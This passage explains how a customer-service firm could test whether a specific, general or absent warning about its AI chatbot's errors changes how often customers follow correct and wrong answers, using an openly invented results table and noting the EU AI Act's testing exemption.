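The customer-service firm can test this in an afternoon or two with 600 paid volunteers and a working prototype. All the volunteers see the AI notice, and the firm randomly divides them into three groups of 200. The first group gets no further warning. The second sees "AI answers are unreliable." The third sees "I sometimes get return deadlines wrong. Please check the date in your order email", with a link to the email. Each person asks about two orders, and the firm plants a wrong deadline in one of the two answers.

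Afterwards the firm measures three things:

- Noticing: it asks who answered the questions, without having mentioned the notice. At least 190 people in each group should answer that it was AI.
- Understanding: it asks what they would do if the chatbot and the order email gave different dates. At least 180 people in the third group should choose the email.
- Reliance: it counts how many followed the correct answer and how many followed the wrong one.

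These reliance results are invented, and the last two rows assume that the real chatbot is right 90% of the time:

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the correct answer | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Followed the wrong answer | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Overall reliance in real use | 78% | 58% | 78% |
| Followed a correct answer or rejected a wrong one | 76% | 60% | 80% |

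Both warnings stop the same number of people from following the wrong answer. The general one also stops people from following correct answers, so it leaves customers worse off than no warning. The specific one hardly changes overall reliance, so a survey about trust might have shown no effect, even though customers make better decisions.

The specific warning reduces reliance on the wrong answer by 20 percentage points compared with no warning, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 30. The interval for the change in reliance on the correct answer runs from −6 to +10 points. The firm can conclude that the warning prevents mistakes and probably does little harm, but it would need a much larger test to find out whether the warning makes people follow correct answers more often.

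If the warning fails, the three measures can help the firm decide what to fix. The firm should move the warning if people didn't notice it and reword it if they misunderstood it. If they noticed and understood it but still followed the wrong answer, checking is probably too much work, and the firm should show the date from the order email in the chat window.

The firm should also have some volunteers come back for a tenth conversation, because people stop noticing a notice that never changes, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". To find out how the AI notice itself affects trust, the firm can omit it for one group of volunteers who know they are testing a prototype. It can't do this with real customers, because the AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.
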